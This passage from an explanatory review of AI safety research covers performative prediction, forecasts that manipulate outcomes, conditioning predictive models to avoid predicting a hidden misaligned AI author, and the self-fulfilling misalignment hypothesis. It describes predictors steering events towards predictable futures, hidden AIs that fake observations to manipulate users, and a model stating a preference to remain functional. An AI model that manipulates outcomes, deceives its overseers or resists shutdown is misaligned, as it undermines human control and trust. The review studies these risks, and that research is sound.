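The two outer fixed points again tie, at a loss of 0.09, but a forecaster that isn't limited to fixed points can break the tie by doing better. Announcing that a run is certain makes its true probability 94.6% and reduces the loss to 0.054, the lowest possible. Among forecasts that keep a run unlikely, the best is about 0.03, with a loss of about 0.078. Minimising squared error therefore makes a run likely, but only because the middle fixed point is at 0.6 instead of 0.5.

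A scoring rule can also favour one outcome directly. For example, it might give the forecaster a fixed bonus whenever the bank fails. If forecasts had no effect on the bank, this bonus would not change which forecast was best, so the rule would still be proper. But the bonus rewards the forecaster for causing a run when forecasts do affect the bank.

### How far the best-scoring forecast can be from honest

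Choosing a different scoring rule does not solve the problem in general. A rule is strictly proper if the honest report is the only best report when the report has no influence. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any such rule and any number strictly between 0 and 1, there is a possible *f* whose only fixed point is that number and under which a dishonest forecast scores better than the honest one. This can happen even when the world dampens the forecast's influence, as in the shortage example.

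They also show that these cases are typical. If *f* is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, then with probability 1 there is no forecast strictly between the extremes that is both honest and best-scoring. Squared error with two outcomes shows why. Unless the best forecast is 0 or 1, it has to satisfy

$$p - f(p) = \left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) f'(p)$$

where *f*′(*p*) is the slope of *f*, or how much the true chance changes per unit change in the forecast. The left-hand side is the error. It is zero only if the forecast is exactly one half or has no influence at that point, and either would be a coincidence. When a higher forecast makes the event more likely, the best-scoring forecast is further from one half than the true chance is, so it is overconfident.

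The same formula fits an example from Perdomo and colleagues, in which a coin's bias depends partly on the score a model assigns to it. With one choice of numbers, the honest forecast is a 75% chance of heads, but the forecast with the lowest loss is about 83%, which makes the true chance about 77%.

Oesterheld and colleagues also set limits on the error for any number of outcomes. Let *L<sub>f</sub>* be the steepest slope of *f*. Let *G* be the expected score of an honest forecast, *L<sub>G</sub>* its steepest slope and *γ* its smallest curvature. If *p* is the best-scoring forecast, then

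$$\|p - f(p)\| \le \frac{L_f L_G}{\gamma}$$

If *L<sub>f</sub>* is below 1, there is only one fixed point *p*\*, and

$$\|p - p^*\| \le \frac{L_f L_G}{(1-L_f)\,\gamma}$$

For squared error with two outcomes, the first limit means the forecast can differ from the true chance by at most half the slope. In the shortage example, the slope is 0.5, so the limit is 0.25, and the error was 0.2. The second limit is 0.5, and the best-scoring forecast was 0.4 away from the honest one.

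When there are only two outcomes and the slope has a known limit, a scoring rule can be designed to bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any such rule must treat errors very unevenly. Under the rule they construct, if the slope is 0.5 and the permitted error is 0.01 on their distance measure, errors near two thirds count about 360 times as much as errors near one half. A model trained with this rule might learn to predict well in one range and badly in another.

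With three outcomes, even this is impossible. Under any proper rule, the best-scoring forecast in some cases has an error above some minimum, and for small slopes this minimum grows at least in proportion to the slope. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, so choosing the loss carefully cannot guarantee honest forecasts if the model takes its own influence into account.

Oesterheld and colleagues also ran simulations with squared error. With two outcomes, the largest errors reached the theoretical limit for slopes up to 0.5. They shrank at steeper slopes, because a slope near 1 is close to self-prediction, where every forecast is accurate. With five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear versions of *f*, of which 948 gave a result within the time allowed. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 away from the true probabilities and 0.15 away from the fixed point.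 Errors this large would matter for many decisions, but real forecasts may not influence events the way random linear functions do.

The theorems concern a forecaster that knows *f* and reports whatever scores best. They do not show that training a network to predict text produces such a forecaster.

### Why the incentive could be dangerous

Hubinger and colleagues consider this influence a major safety problem for predictive models, separate from the risk of predicting a misaligned author. A model that chose its predictions partly for their effects would be selecting among futures by a standard nobody chose. They point out that living humans are harder to predict than dead ones, so very predictable worlds are not generally good.

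A predictor's incentive to influence what it predicts doesn't require a long-term plan. Even a model whose only objective is the accuracy of its current prediction does better if that prediction brings about something easy to predict. The resulting forecast may not match the model's beliefs, so it could be useless as well as dangerous.

People might refuse to act on a forecast that would lead to disaster, so it would not be a fixed point. Hubinger and colleagues reply that this only rules out futures that look bad to the forecast's readers. It could therefore favour predictable futures that merely look good, and people are poor judges of complicated outcomes in the distant future. Some futures that look bad can also come true. If investors believe a forecast that a share price will fall, each is better off selling, even though all would prefer the price to rise.

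The incentive can only be as strong as the forecast's influence. Most forecasts change almost nothing, and a forecast of tomorrow's rainfall that nobody reads has no effect at all. A single number predicting a company's share price can only lead to things investors might do after reading it, and those don't include anything as drastic as human extinction. The more extreme scenarios require a predictor whose outputs are long, persuasive and widely followed. Language models can produce such outputs because they can write entire reports and plans.

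Developers could add a preference for good outcomes to the training objective. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that the system would then choose its outputs to achieve those outcomes, which would make it an agent instead of a predictor. Developers could also try to remove the influence, for example by asking the model to predict what would happen if nobody read its forecast.

### Training that ignores the influence

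A forecaster can respond to its own influence without exploiting it. It estimates the true chance, treats that number as fixed while it updates its forecast, and repeats the process after people have reacted to the new forecast. Machine-learning researchers call the fixing step a stop-gradient, because the calculation of how to change the model ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome.

In the shortage example, a forecaster that starts at zero observes a true chance of 0.2 and moves its forecast there. This raises the true chance to 0.3, and the next forecasts are 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375. They approach the honest answer of 0.4, even though it has a higher loss than the initial forecast of zero. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under suitable conditions, several methods of this kind end at or near a fixed point. Which fixed point a method reaches depends on factors such as where it starts,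 not on which one scores best.

In the bank example, a forecaster that starts below 0.6 ends at 0.1, and one that starts above 0.6 ends at 0.9. An arbitrary first guess can determine what happens to the bank, even though neither forecaster is trying to ruin it or keep it stable.

Perdomo and colleagues study the general version of this process, in which a developer repeatedly retrains a model on data that the previous version influenced. If *θ<sub>t</sub>* stands for the model's parameters in round *t*, *D*(*θ<sub>t</sub>*) for the distribution of data that results from using that model, and *ℓ* for the loss, the next round's parameters are

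$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it causes leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is measured on the data it causes. The stable and optimal models are usually different, as are the forecasts of 0.4 and zero in the shortage example.

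Their main theorem says that retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here the sensitivity *ε* is how far the data can shift per unit change in the parameters. The smoothness *β* limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change, and *γ* is now the minimum curvature of the loss. For a single probability under squared error, *β* and *γ* are equal, so the condition is that the slope of *f* is below 1. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, states that each round multiplies the remaining distance from the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*.

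If any of the theorem's assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose a forecast of at least 50% for a traffic jam keeps enough drivers at home to prevent it, while any lower forecast guarantees a jam. A model retrained on the results will alternate between forecasts of 100% and 0% forever, because no forecast is a fixed point. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such sudden changes are common in practice, since people often act only when a prediction crosses a threshold.

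Much of what a model predicts does not depend on its predictions. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that retraining can then reach a stable point even when the predictions have more influence. If 60% of the data is independent of the model, the rest can be two and a half times as sensitive to its predictions as the original condition allows. But outside events can also move the stable point, so the model may have to keep tracking it.

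Stable models do not always predict well. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models must be close together when the data is not very sensitive and the loss has enough curvature. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that even then, retraining can converge to a stable model with the highest loss of any model. In its example, this happens when *ε* is more than half of *γ*/*β*.

A small change to the shortage example has the same effect. If *f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*, the honest forecast is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25. That is the highest loss of any forecast, and announcing either 0 or 1 reduces it to 0.2. The honest forecast is a failure if the only goal is a low loss, but not if the goal is to know the true chance. For safety, the second goal seems right, even though an honest predictor can then score poorly.

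The retraining theorem does not directly cover language models, because the loss of a large neural network does not curve upwards everywhere as a function of its parameters. The reasoning about stop-gradients applies more widely. A comment in the online discussion *Self supervised learning and manipulative predictions* gives the example of a system that predicts new European Union laws. If it predicts a law about potatoes and the actual law is about corn, training makes "corn" more likely next time. This update does not favour the prediction that would have been easiest to bring about. The system may approach a fixed point, but training does not search for the fixed point with the lowest loss.

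A predictor can still influence its subject without making a deliberate choice. Suppose a model predicts A or B by sampling from its own probabilities. A prediction of B always comes true, but a prediction of A comes true only 99% of the time. If the model gives A a probability of *p*, A will happen with probability 0.99*p*, so the only fixed point is zero. A model that retrains on the results will slowly become certain of B, even though it never takes its own influence into account. Starting from 50%, the probability of A falls to about 18% after 100 rounds of exact retraining.

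The training method also matters. If a model announces forecasts and, once the outcomes are known, developers use reinforcement learning to make the high-scoring ones more likely, the reward includes the effects of each announcement. In the shortage example, forecasts of zero would receive a higher average reward than forecasts of 0.4, so training would push the model towards zero. This cannot happen with questions about the past or text that already exists, because announcing a forecast cannot change what the model is predicting.

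Hubinger and colleagues accept that training on historical text gives a model no reason to account for its own influence, but they point out that it gives no reason to ignore that influence either, because the model's predictions could not have changed any of the outcomes in the data. A model might learn to estimate what will happen, or it might learn to choose whichever prediction will be most accurate given the effects of making it. Both strategies would have the same loss on historical text, and would lead to different behavior only when people started acting on the predictions.

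Ordinary pretraining seems more likely to produce a model that simply reports its estimate than one that chooses a report by comparing the effects of many possible reports, because simply reporting an estimate takes fewer steps. But this is only a guess about what networks learn, and reinforcement learning on real consequences would make the second kind of model more likely.

### Predictors that predict one another

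Hiding a model's forecast from everyone may not restore a single correct answer if other predictors exist. Suppose that nobody reads model A's forecast, and the chance of a shortage depends only on the forecast of a second model, B, which newspapers print. If B is a copy of A and receives the same question and data, it will give the same answer, *p*, and the chance of a shortage will be 0.2 + 0.5*p*. Model A then has the original problem, even though its own output has no effect on anything.

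A's forecast depends on how it treats the connection. If A takes B's forecast as given and estimates the chance from that, 0.4 is the only answer consistent with both models being accurate. If A reasons that its copy will choose whatever it chooses, a forecast of zero again gives the lowest loss. The second kind of reasoning resembles a view in decision theory that an agent should choose as if it were also choosing for every exact copy of itself.

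This problem can arise even if the models are not identical. Hubinger and colleagues expect the world that a model predicts to contain other predictive models and people who consult them. The model then has to predict what those predictors will say, while they may be trying to predict what it will say. It could stop this regress by simulating only a few levels of prediction and assuming some simple forecast at the last one. Hubinger and colleagues find this less worrying than a direct search for a fixed point, but it is unclear what forecast the model would assume.

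The bottom-level assumption hardly matters in the shortage example. A model that assumes a forecast of zero at the bottom level and works up through five levels reaches 0.3875, close to the accurate forecast of 0.4. But in the bank example of Oesterheld and colleagues, a bottom-level guess slightly below 0.6 moves the forecast towards calm, and one slightly above 0.6 moves it towards a run. Two equally capable models could therefore give opposite forecasts because of an unstated assumption. Either forecast would turn out roughly right if the public believed it.

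Feeding a model's outputs back into it as prompts causes a related problem. Hubinger and colleagues consider developers who have a model write up a long research project in stages, using each stage's output as the prompt for the next. A model that cared about more than its current prediction might choose early outputs that made later ones easier to predict. Even a model that cared only about its current prediction might judge that humans were unlikely to have produced so much research so quickly, and correctly conclude that a predictor like itself had written it. It would then have to predict how such a predictor would continue. Hubinger and colleagues consider this dangerous because the model might not expect that predictor to be aligned.

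AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, routinely predict their own behavior. If an agent writes that it will delete a file and the surrounding software then deletes it, the prediction has caused the event. *A case for LLMs as self predictors* builds on this to define an action as a belief that is more likely to be true because the predictor believes it, such as someone's belief that they will pick up a glass of water, which leads them to do so. A goal is then something that the predictor expects to happen and that depends on its actions, such as no longer being thirsty. According to the essay, this definition does not yet explain long-term goals that seem unlikely at first, such as winning an Olympic medal.

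On this account, an agent's predictions about its own next step are close to the case where *f*(*p*) = *p* for every *p*. The agent cannot use accuracy to decide whether to delete the file, because its prediction will be right either way. Something else has to determine its choice, such as the character it has learned to play or the rewards it received in post-training. The essay suggests that the sense of identity developers give a model may therefore matter as much as the goals they set for it.

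## The view that careful conditioning can keep a model predicting humans

If a strong predictor is fairly safe when it predicts people but dangerous when it predicts AI systems, developers could try to keep it predicting people. They would give the model a description of a world in which no dangerous AI existed and capable researchers had time to do some important work, and the model would predict what those researchers wrote. Several people worked on this idea in 2022, and Hubinger and colleagues developed it at length in 2023.

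The view grew out of a question from Evan Hubinger. *Conditioning Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) took up that question. Suppose a language model plays a character called Alice, who seems trustworthy. Developers might find out whether she is deceptive by changing the rest of the text. For example, they could add that a laboratory has perfected tools for inspecting AI systems and will give a prize to any deceptive system that confesses before the tools expose it.

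In a follow-up, *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* (2022), Jermyn suspected that no number of such traps would guarantee a trustworthy AI, and thought predicting human researchers was more promising. With a perfect predictor, developers could describe a world that strictly bans machine learning, where researchers spend thousands of years on an alignment method that a computer can verify. The ban would keep dangerous AI out of the predicted world. If people can solve alignment, the model should then predict their solution. Real predictors are not that good, so Jermyn then asked what developers could still do if a model could not reliably predict worlds very unlike ours.

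*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (Jose, 2022) explains why a predictor might be safer to ask than an agent. Conditioning selects outcomes by how likely they are, not by how well they achieve a goal. A predictor asked for a world with a lot of paperclips describes somebody buying them from a shop, not a machine that turns everything into paperclips.

Training a model to imitate particular people would probably limit it to their level, but a predictor can predict researchers it has never encountered, such as a team with better colleagues and several more years to work. Hubinger and colleagues concluded in 2023 that careful conditioning was the safest known way to get AI to do work up to the highest level people could plausibly reach.

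### The limit on every condition

Developers can only condition on things they could observe, and a hidden AI might have faked any of them. James Lucassen and Evan Hubinger work out what this costs in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (Lucassen and Hubinger, 2022). Let *m* be the probability, in the model's view, that a misaligned AI already exists and is secretly manipulating events. Let *q* be the probability that the condition would come about without such an AI. Lucassen and Hubinger assume that the AI could foresee what developers will ask for and would almost certainly arrange it. Bayes' rule then gives

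$$P(\text{hidden AI} \mid \text{condition}) = \frac{m}{m + (1-m)\,q}$$

If *m* is one in 10,000, the results are:

| Ordinary probability of the condition (*q*) | Chance that a hidden AI arranged it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% |

Once a condition is about as unlikely as the hidden AI, the model is as likely to predict the AI's writing as a person's. Extra detail makes this worse, because each detail lowers *q* without changing *m*. Lucassen and Hubinger therefore advise using the broadest condition that would produce the result. For example, a condition saying that countries began to cooperate on AI is safer than one that names the treaty, the city and everyone who signed.

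Both probabilities are the model's own, and developers may misjudge them. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that has a better theory of international politics than any person and is nearly certain that no nuclear war will happen. A condition that users consider only mildly unlikely, such as a nuclear war, could then be strong evidence of manipulation under the model's probabilities. Developers could query the model for its probabilities of future events, but this is harder for hypothetical versions of the present. *m* could also be high by the time a very strong predictor exists, if only because nobody can be sure what other laboratories have built.

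The limit is much looser if the hidden AI cannot reliably produce the right observation. If it succeeds with probability *s*, then *ms* replaces *m* in the numerator and in the first term of the denominator. If *s* is one in ten, the 50% in the table falls to 9%. In a discussion beneath Lucassen and Hubinger's essay, Jermyn suggested that developers could lower *s* by choosing a condition at random. For instance, they could pick one of 1,000 weather patterns, any of which might be enough to push politics in a useful direction.

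Lucassen replied that this gains nothing over a vaguer condition. If the 1,000 patterns are mutually exclusive and each has a one-in-a-million chance, an AI that has to guess will be right once in 1,000 attempts, so the evidence for it is 1,000 times weaker. But the chance that *some* pattern on the list occurs is one in 1,000, and conditioning on that alone would weaken the evidence by the same factor. Jermyn accepted the point, though Lucassen thought more complicated cases might still offer a gain with no drawback. The reply also assumes that the AI knows the list and wants to deceive the users of predictors.

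The model's suspicion that its data comes from a simulation sets another limit of the same form, and careful prompting cannot lower it.

### Whether to predict a plan or carry it out

Given these risks, researchers might do better to attempt the work themselves. Lucassen and Hubinger compare the two options for a plan that would succeed in reality with probability *c*. Developers who carry it out succeed with that probability. Developers who condition on its success, and read what the predicted researchers wrote, get a genuine result with probability

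$$\frac{(1-m)\,c}{(1-m)\,c + m}$$

If a plan has a 1% chance of success and *m* is one in 10,000, this is 99%. The model has only predicted a world in which the plan happened to work, without improving the plan itself.

The prediction is better whenever *c* is below 1 − *m*/(1 − *m*). If *m* is 10%, the prediction is better than any plan with less than an 89% chance of success, but if *m* is 50% or more, it is never better. The comparison favors prediction because it assumes a perfect predictor and treats every result without a hidden AI as a success.

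Predicted researchers only have to write their solution down, even if their own world can no longer use it. But developers can take only text out of a predicted world. A treaty signed there has no force here, and a generation of experienced researchers there can help developers only through text, such as a manual or a long interview.

### Worlds with less AI in them

The simplest request is for text from the near future. Jermyn suggests asking for the contents of the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss this kind of work, five years from now. This request doesn't depend on an unlikely condition, so it doesn't make a hidden AI more probable. The remaining danger is that somebody builds a misaligned AI within the period being predicted. If the chance of that were 2% a year, it would be 10% over five years and 64% over fifty.

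Developers could also steer the research gently by conditioning on people spending more time on the questions that seem most important. Or they could condition on the five years having passed and ask what the researchers wish they had done instead, which might reveal the flaws in a line of research before anyone spends years on it.

These requests were more attractive in 2022 than they are now. AI systems already do a growing share of AI research, so a model with recent training data would predict that AI will write much of what such a forum contains in five years. Asking for a shorter period helps, but it also limits how much progress the predicted researchers can plausibly make. A great discovery within a year is an unlikely condition, so requiring one makes the model more likely to predict text secretly written by an AI.

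Developers can get more time by describing events that would slow AI down. Hubinger and colleagues list a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, a supply chain breakdown, a steep rise in the price of computing, a severe solar flare and an AI winter, when funding and interest collapse. Jermyn suggests describing a United States ban on exporting AI chip designs. Companies design most of these chips there and manufacture them abroad, so they would lose several years building new factories.

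A mild condition like this can remove more danger than it adds. Suppose the ban has a one-in-ten chance of happening and would halve the yearly danger in the example above. If *m* is one in 10,000, the condition raises the chance of a hidden AI to only 0.1% and lowers the danger over five years from about 10% to 5%.

In the most drastic of these proposals, Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on a nuclear war that sets civilisation back a long way but leaves enough AI safety researchers alive to continue their work for many years. They consider such a war likely enough to use as a condition. However, the survivors would have few computers and more urgent problems than alignment, so requiring them to make great progress would make the condition much less likely.

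Jermyn also considers conditioning the model on a whole civilisation turning away from AI, perhaps through a new religion that sees dignity only in the products of human work. A series of convenient changes in human values looks like manipulation, so developers should first make AI development very unlikely in the predicted history and then look for the cultural change, preferably in small steps. A reader doubted that anyone could predict a thousand years of history before dangerous AI arrived. Jermyn was unsure too, but hoped the difficulty would grow more slowly than the length of the history, since a clever model could take shortcuts.

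Strange conditions can also affect the predicted people. If a company made all its decisions by asking a model to continue an interview with Bill Gates, the predicted Gates might realise from the questions that he was in a simulation, and nobody knows how he would respond. The predicted researchers in a very unlikely world could become suspicious for similar reasons. Hubinger and colleagues think that plausible conditions would mostly avoid this.

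Conditioning a model on a future event cannot rule out an AI that already exists. A disaster next year might stop new AI systems from being built, but a hidden AI could have faked the reports of the disaster. This limit therefore applies to every proposal of this kind, however thoroughly the described event would end AI research.

### Moving the question into the past

Developers can lower *m* itself by training a model only on text from before some date and asking it about the years between then and now. *m* is then the probability a reader of that older text would give to a hidden superintelligence. If this reduced *m* from one in 10,000 to one in ten million, a condition with a probability of one in 100,000 would have a risk of 1%.

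Training only on text from before a cut-off date makes a model less capable, because it has less text to learn from. Jermyn thinks that a cut-off before the internet would probably leave too little data to be useful. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that people could assemble very large collections of the text available now, for developers to use after AI writing has become far more common.

Developers could instead train a model on all the data and ask it about an alternative past, but the prompt would then conflict with the training data. A model trained on data up to 2022 has evidence that there was no nuclear war in 2020, so a prompt that reports one might lead it to predict fiction, or text by an AI that had falsified the historical record. Developers would be relying on the model to disregard that evidence and predict how events would have unfolded. Jermyn's restricted version of the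 programme rules out conditioning on an alternative past and allows only conditions on events after the training data ends.

Even a model with no recent data may still condition on the recent fact that somebody built it. It might then predict only histories that lead to its own creation. This would defeat the purpose of going back in time, which was to avoid worlds with powerful AI.

### Accepting that an AI may be the author

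Developers only need to exclude misaligned AI authors, so they could describe a world where people build advanced AI more safely, for example by copying the structure of human brains into computers. Hubinger and colleagues raise the objection that anyone who knows a safe way to build advanced AI could build it without asking a predictor what would happen.

A predicted world can contain things that ours lacks. Its laboratories might cooperate more closely, test their systems more thoroughly or better understand how those systems work. Developers could also condition the model on news that a method worked, even if they don't know the details of how it works. This helps if the model gives the method some chance of working. If it gives the method no chance, its predictions will treat the reports as mistaken or manipulated.

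Hubinger and colleagues think the proposal works better as a backstop. A condition meant to exclude AI altogether could also specify that experts agree on a relatively safe way to build AI. If the model still predicts an AI author, that author is somewhat more likely to be aligned.

Another approach is to remove all AI writing from the training data. The model would still train on many documents about AI systems but none written by them, and might learn that its source excludes AI writing. The filter would have to be extremely good, because even a few missed documents would contradict that rule. The model could also learn a narrower rule, such as that the source excludes text in the recognisable style of today's chatbots. Experiments are needed to determine how models generalise from filtered data.

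Even a perfect filter for AI-written text would miss text that a misaligned superintelligence had persuaded people to write. Lucassen and Hubinger consider instead filtering out the information that makes a hidden AI seem likely. That would lower *m* directly, but the model would also lose knowledge it needs for the research.

Developers could also accept only machine-checkable proofs. AI systems can now produce these for results that people had failed to prove, but outside pure mathematics, somebody still has to decide what to prove. A proof that a training method satisfies a formal definition of safety is only as good as the definition, and if the model also wrote the definition, its users are again trusting the unknown author.

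An author could also use a valid proof to influence a reader, since most theorems have many proofs and the author could choose among them or add comments. Developers could have a computer check the proof and then delete it, keeping only the fact that the theorem is true. This leaves very little room for manipulation, but the developers lose any explanation the proof contained.

### Asking for advice, and asking many times

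Developers who don't know which condition to use could ask the model to predict advice on conditioning. People are more likely to make progress on how to condition predictors than to solve alignment outright, so if a document contains good advice, that is weaker evidence that an AI wrote it than if it contained a full solution to alignment. But developers would still need some reason to trust that a person wrote the predicted advice, which is the problem the advice was meant to solve.

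The predicted experts might also conclude that no safe method exists. A careful laboratory that had used its lead over competitors to build a powerful predictor would then have wasted that lead. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want people to work on the question beforehand. They add that this work would raise the probability the model assigns to later success, which would make the request safer.

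Developers could sometimes split a large problem into parts and run the model on each part separately, having it predict only a short period under a likely condition each time. This works better for subjects that divide into separate questions. Some research needs a long sequence of ideas, each building on the last, which many short runs cannot supply.

The risk also grows with the number of runs. If each run has a 1% chance of predicting a misaligned AI, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one such prediction in 100 runs is 63%. Because the programme assumes that reading even one such prediction could be fatal, it would allow far fewer than 100 runs.

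The total risk may be lower if the runs are not independent. Suppose the developers are 99% sure that the model will predict people, but the model's own prediction is certain, so it would give the same kind of author every time. Then 100 runs carry no more risk than one. Lucassen and Hubinger expect some correlation of this kind, because a strong model should have more information about the world than its users do. They also note that a hidden AI could reduce the correlation by keeping its traces off the internet, which would leave the model uncertain.

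Taking the majority view among several answers could reduce the influence of a single bad prediction. It would not help if one bad prediction were enough to cause harm, for example by attacking the computer that compares the answers.

Whether to split a plan depends on how unlikely it is. If a plan has two independent steps, each with a one-in-100 chance of success, and *m* is 1%, conditioning on both steps in one run gives a genuine result only about 1% of the time. Separate runs for each step give two genuine results 25% of the time, if the runs are independent. A single run does better for easier plans. If *m* is 10% and the steps have a 90% and a 10% chance of success, one run gives a genuine result 45% of the time, while two runs both give genuine results 42% of the time.

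Developers might try to get a longer sequence of ideas by putting the output of one run into the prompt for the next. They would ask for five years of research, condition on that research existing today, and ask for five more. Jermyn warns that the sudden appearance of years of future research almost guarantees that a powerful AI was involved.

The formula shows how quickly a hidden AI becomes the more likely explanation. Suppose five years of progress has a one-in-1,000 chance of appearing overnight without a hidden AI, and ten years of progress has a one-in-a-million chance. With *m* at one in 10,000, the chance of a hidden AI is 9% after the first import and 99% after the second. Each import makes the ordinary explanation less likely, while the probability of an AI that faked everything from the start hardly changes. People can still read one answer and use what they learn to write a better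 question, as long as they don't present the answer to the model as something that already exists in its world.

Training a model on its outputs also makes it more likely to predict text by AI authors. In imitative amplification, a person answers a hard question by dividing it among copies of a model, and developers then train the model to give the combined answer directly. They repeat this with the improved model, and each round adds AI-written text to the training data.

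Hubinger and colleagues still see some hope for this method. If the model predicts what the finished process would answer, it should be no more dangerous than that process, and training might be faster. But if it predicts a misaligned AI in any round, it will learn from that prediction in later rounds. The process could also have several self-consistent end points, unless people always divide a question into strictly simpler ones.

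### The level of the best human groups

None of these methods can get a model to produce work that no group of people could do, because the model would be certain that an AI had done it. Hubinger and colleagues set the limit at what a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. They hope that the first AI systems able to transform the world will still be below this limit, and that work below it will be enough to help align the more powerful systems that follow.

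The most cautious version of the programme is to ask the model for less. If a model cannot solve the alignment problem, asking it for a full solution makes it more likely to predict an AI author and has no benefit. Hubinger and colleagues suggest preparing a list of increasingly demanding conditions, measuring the quality of the work at each stage, and stopping when it no longer improves.

Some training methods give developers finer control. A decision transformer, for example, learns to produce outputs that match a stated score, so developers can ask for good work without asking for the best imaginable. But they can also easily ask for a score far higher than any in the training data, which would be more dangerous than ordinary reinforcement learning.

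A very modest request can still be useful. A model could predict the work of a particular researcher who has slept well and is in a good mood. People are much more productive on their best days than on their worst, so an unbroken series of one person's best days could be valuable, even though that person could do all of the work.

AI systems have since passed human experts in parts of mathematics, solving problems that had defeated specialists for decades. Nobody can test whether an ideal group of people would have solved these problems with five more years. They might have solved some, but it is hard to believe they would have solved them all. The hope that capabilities would stay within human reach has therefore probably failed in mathematics, and a developer who allowed a model to predict only people would give up some of what it can do.

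That does not show that AI has passed the best human groups at alignment research, where results are much harder to check. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) still endorses using AI systems as alignment researchers before the hardest problems arrive. But Hubinger expects that people will have to do much of the work, and warns that making the automated researcher trustworthy may require solving some of those hard problems first. It therefore remains an open question whether human-level research would be enough.

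The ceiling also makes the safe range look larger than it is, because people may be able to do a piece of work without being its most likely authors. A strong game of chess today is an example. As AI improves at ordinary research, the work that a model attributes to people by default will fall further below the best that people can do. Developers would need to condition on stronger evidence of a human author, or on a world with much less AI, and both make the condition less likely.

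Hubinger describes a similar effect in post-training. A weak model imitates a superintelligence badly, so training for good results tends to select less ambitious characters, often ones that resemble fictional AIs. A stronger model can imitate one better, so training may then favour the model's best prediction of how a real superintelligence would behave. On this argument, pushing a model to the limit of its abilities affects which character it imitates, even if no prompt asks for superhuman work.

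### Competitors who condition carelessly

A careful developer can control its own prompts but not its competitors'. Hubinger and colleagues expect other companies to copy the leading developer's training method, because inventing a different one is expensive. Trying a different prompt, however, costs almost nothing. Soon after one team had used a powerful predictor safely, others would have similar models, and some would prompt them for text that only an AI could write.

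Even a single laboratory would find this discipline hard to maintain. A curious team member might ask the model about their future great-grandchildren, or about share prices in the year they plan to retire, and read a prediction that a misaligned AI had shaped. Filters could block the most obviously unsafe requests, but the staff would also have to agree on what to test and what to release.

The leading developer would therefore have to achieve something important before less careful users caught up. It could produce alignment research, or use predictions as a warning. Hubinger and colleagues would not trust a prediction that the world will be fine after a new system is released, since a misaligned AI could make things look fine, but they would probably trust a prediction of ruin. A predictor might also find the arguments most likely to persuade other companies to slow down, though Hubinger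 and colleagues stress that the developer should first make sure those arguments are true.

Lucassen and Hubinger describe a tradeoff between speed and caution. Developers who ask a model for too little may run out of time before somebody else causes a disaster, but asking for too much may produce the prediction of a manipulative AI. Lucassen and Hubinger argued in 2022 that developers could accept a small risk of predicting a manipulative AI in exchange for a large reduction in the risk of running out of time, because nobody was yet running such predictions. This tradeoff gets worse as *m* rises, which is likely as powerful AI becomes more common.

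Acting on predictions can raise *m*. If a company does something odd because a predictor suggested it, the event may enter the news and then the training data, where it looks like a sign of manipulation. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend a few reasonable-looking actions with broad effects over many small, strange ones. They also point out that a malicious user could follow every rule for avoiding AI authors and still do great harm, for example by asking for weapon designs from a world where a global war had prevented advanced AI.

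Restricting a model to human authors also has commercial drawbacks. A model that predicts a helpful person will identify itself as a person, which doesn't suit a product that should identify itself as AI. A second model could rewrite the answers, or the first could predict a person pretending to be an AI, but either approach makes the condition stranger. Strong models also do better when they reason at length before answering. Because people and AI systems find different steps difficult, a model that had to divide up a problem as a person would might do much worse than one that could use its own strengths.

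*The Case for Predictive Models* (Hudson, 2024), by a co-author of the 2023 paper, reports that reactions to the programme were mostly positive, but that there was little discussion and the ideas largely failed to catch on. Hudson partly blames the paper's length. The direction of the industry is probably a larger reason. Jose had thought the approach would matter most if language models stayed ahead of systems trained by reinforcement learning, and doubted that the two would remain separate. Developers have since combined the two, and the leading assistants are openly AI characters.

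The approach depends on models trained only to predict behaving as predictors, and much larger models have continued to do so. For this reason, Hubinger now puts the chance that pretraining alone creates a catastrophically misaligned model at 1–5%, down from 5–10% in early 2024. But a developer who used only careful conditioning would probably need a larger model to match what a competitor gets from a smaller one through post-training. The larger model would also be better at predicting a dangerous AI if the conditioning failed. Even an agreement among all developers to condition carefully could therefore increase the risk if it meant waiting for more powerful predictors.

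## The dispute over whether text about AI shapes AI assistants

Hubinger and colleagues had warned about models predicting other AI systems rather than people, but developers built chat assistants, in which a model continues a dialogue where one speaker is an AI. If an assistant works partly by prediction, its replies depend on how the model predicts an AI would behave. Those predictions come from training text, which includes a lot of fiction and research about AI systems that lie, seek power or resist shutdown.

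In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, warned that text about AI could make its own predictions come true. He hypothesized that training a model to predict a blog post about AI systems having bad goals makes the model more likely to adopt bad goals. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* calls this self-fulfilling misalignment.

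Turner is concerned with the model's tendencies, not its knowledge. A model can know that AI systems might deceive people without being deceptive itself. Turner points out that training a model on more mathematics than code makes it more mathematical, but the model still knows that code exists.

Some of Turner's evidence comes from influence functions, a method of estimating which training documents most affected an output. When one model wrote that it preferred to remain functional, the method identified a script featuring HAL 9000, the computer that resists shutdown in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But a reader, Bronson Schoen, noted that the second most influential passage described a man dying of thirst, too weak to move, while a snake watched him. The model could evidently learn about self-preservation from stories about people, so removing the HAL script from the training data might not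 change much. Schoen thought fiction about AI was a greater risk once a model had misbehaved, because the model might then continue in the role of a misaligned AI.

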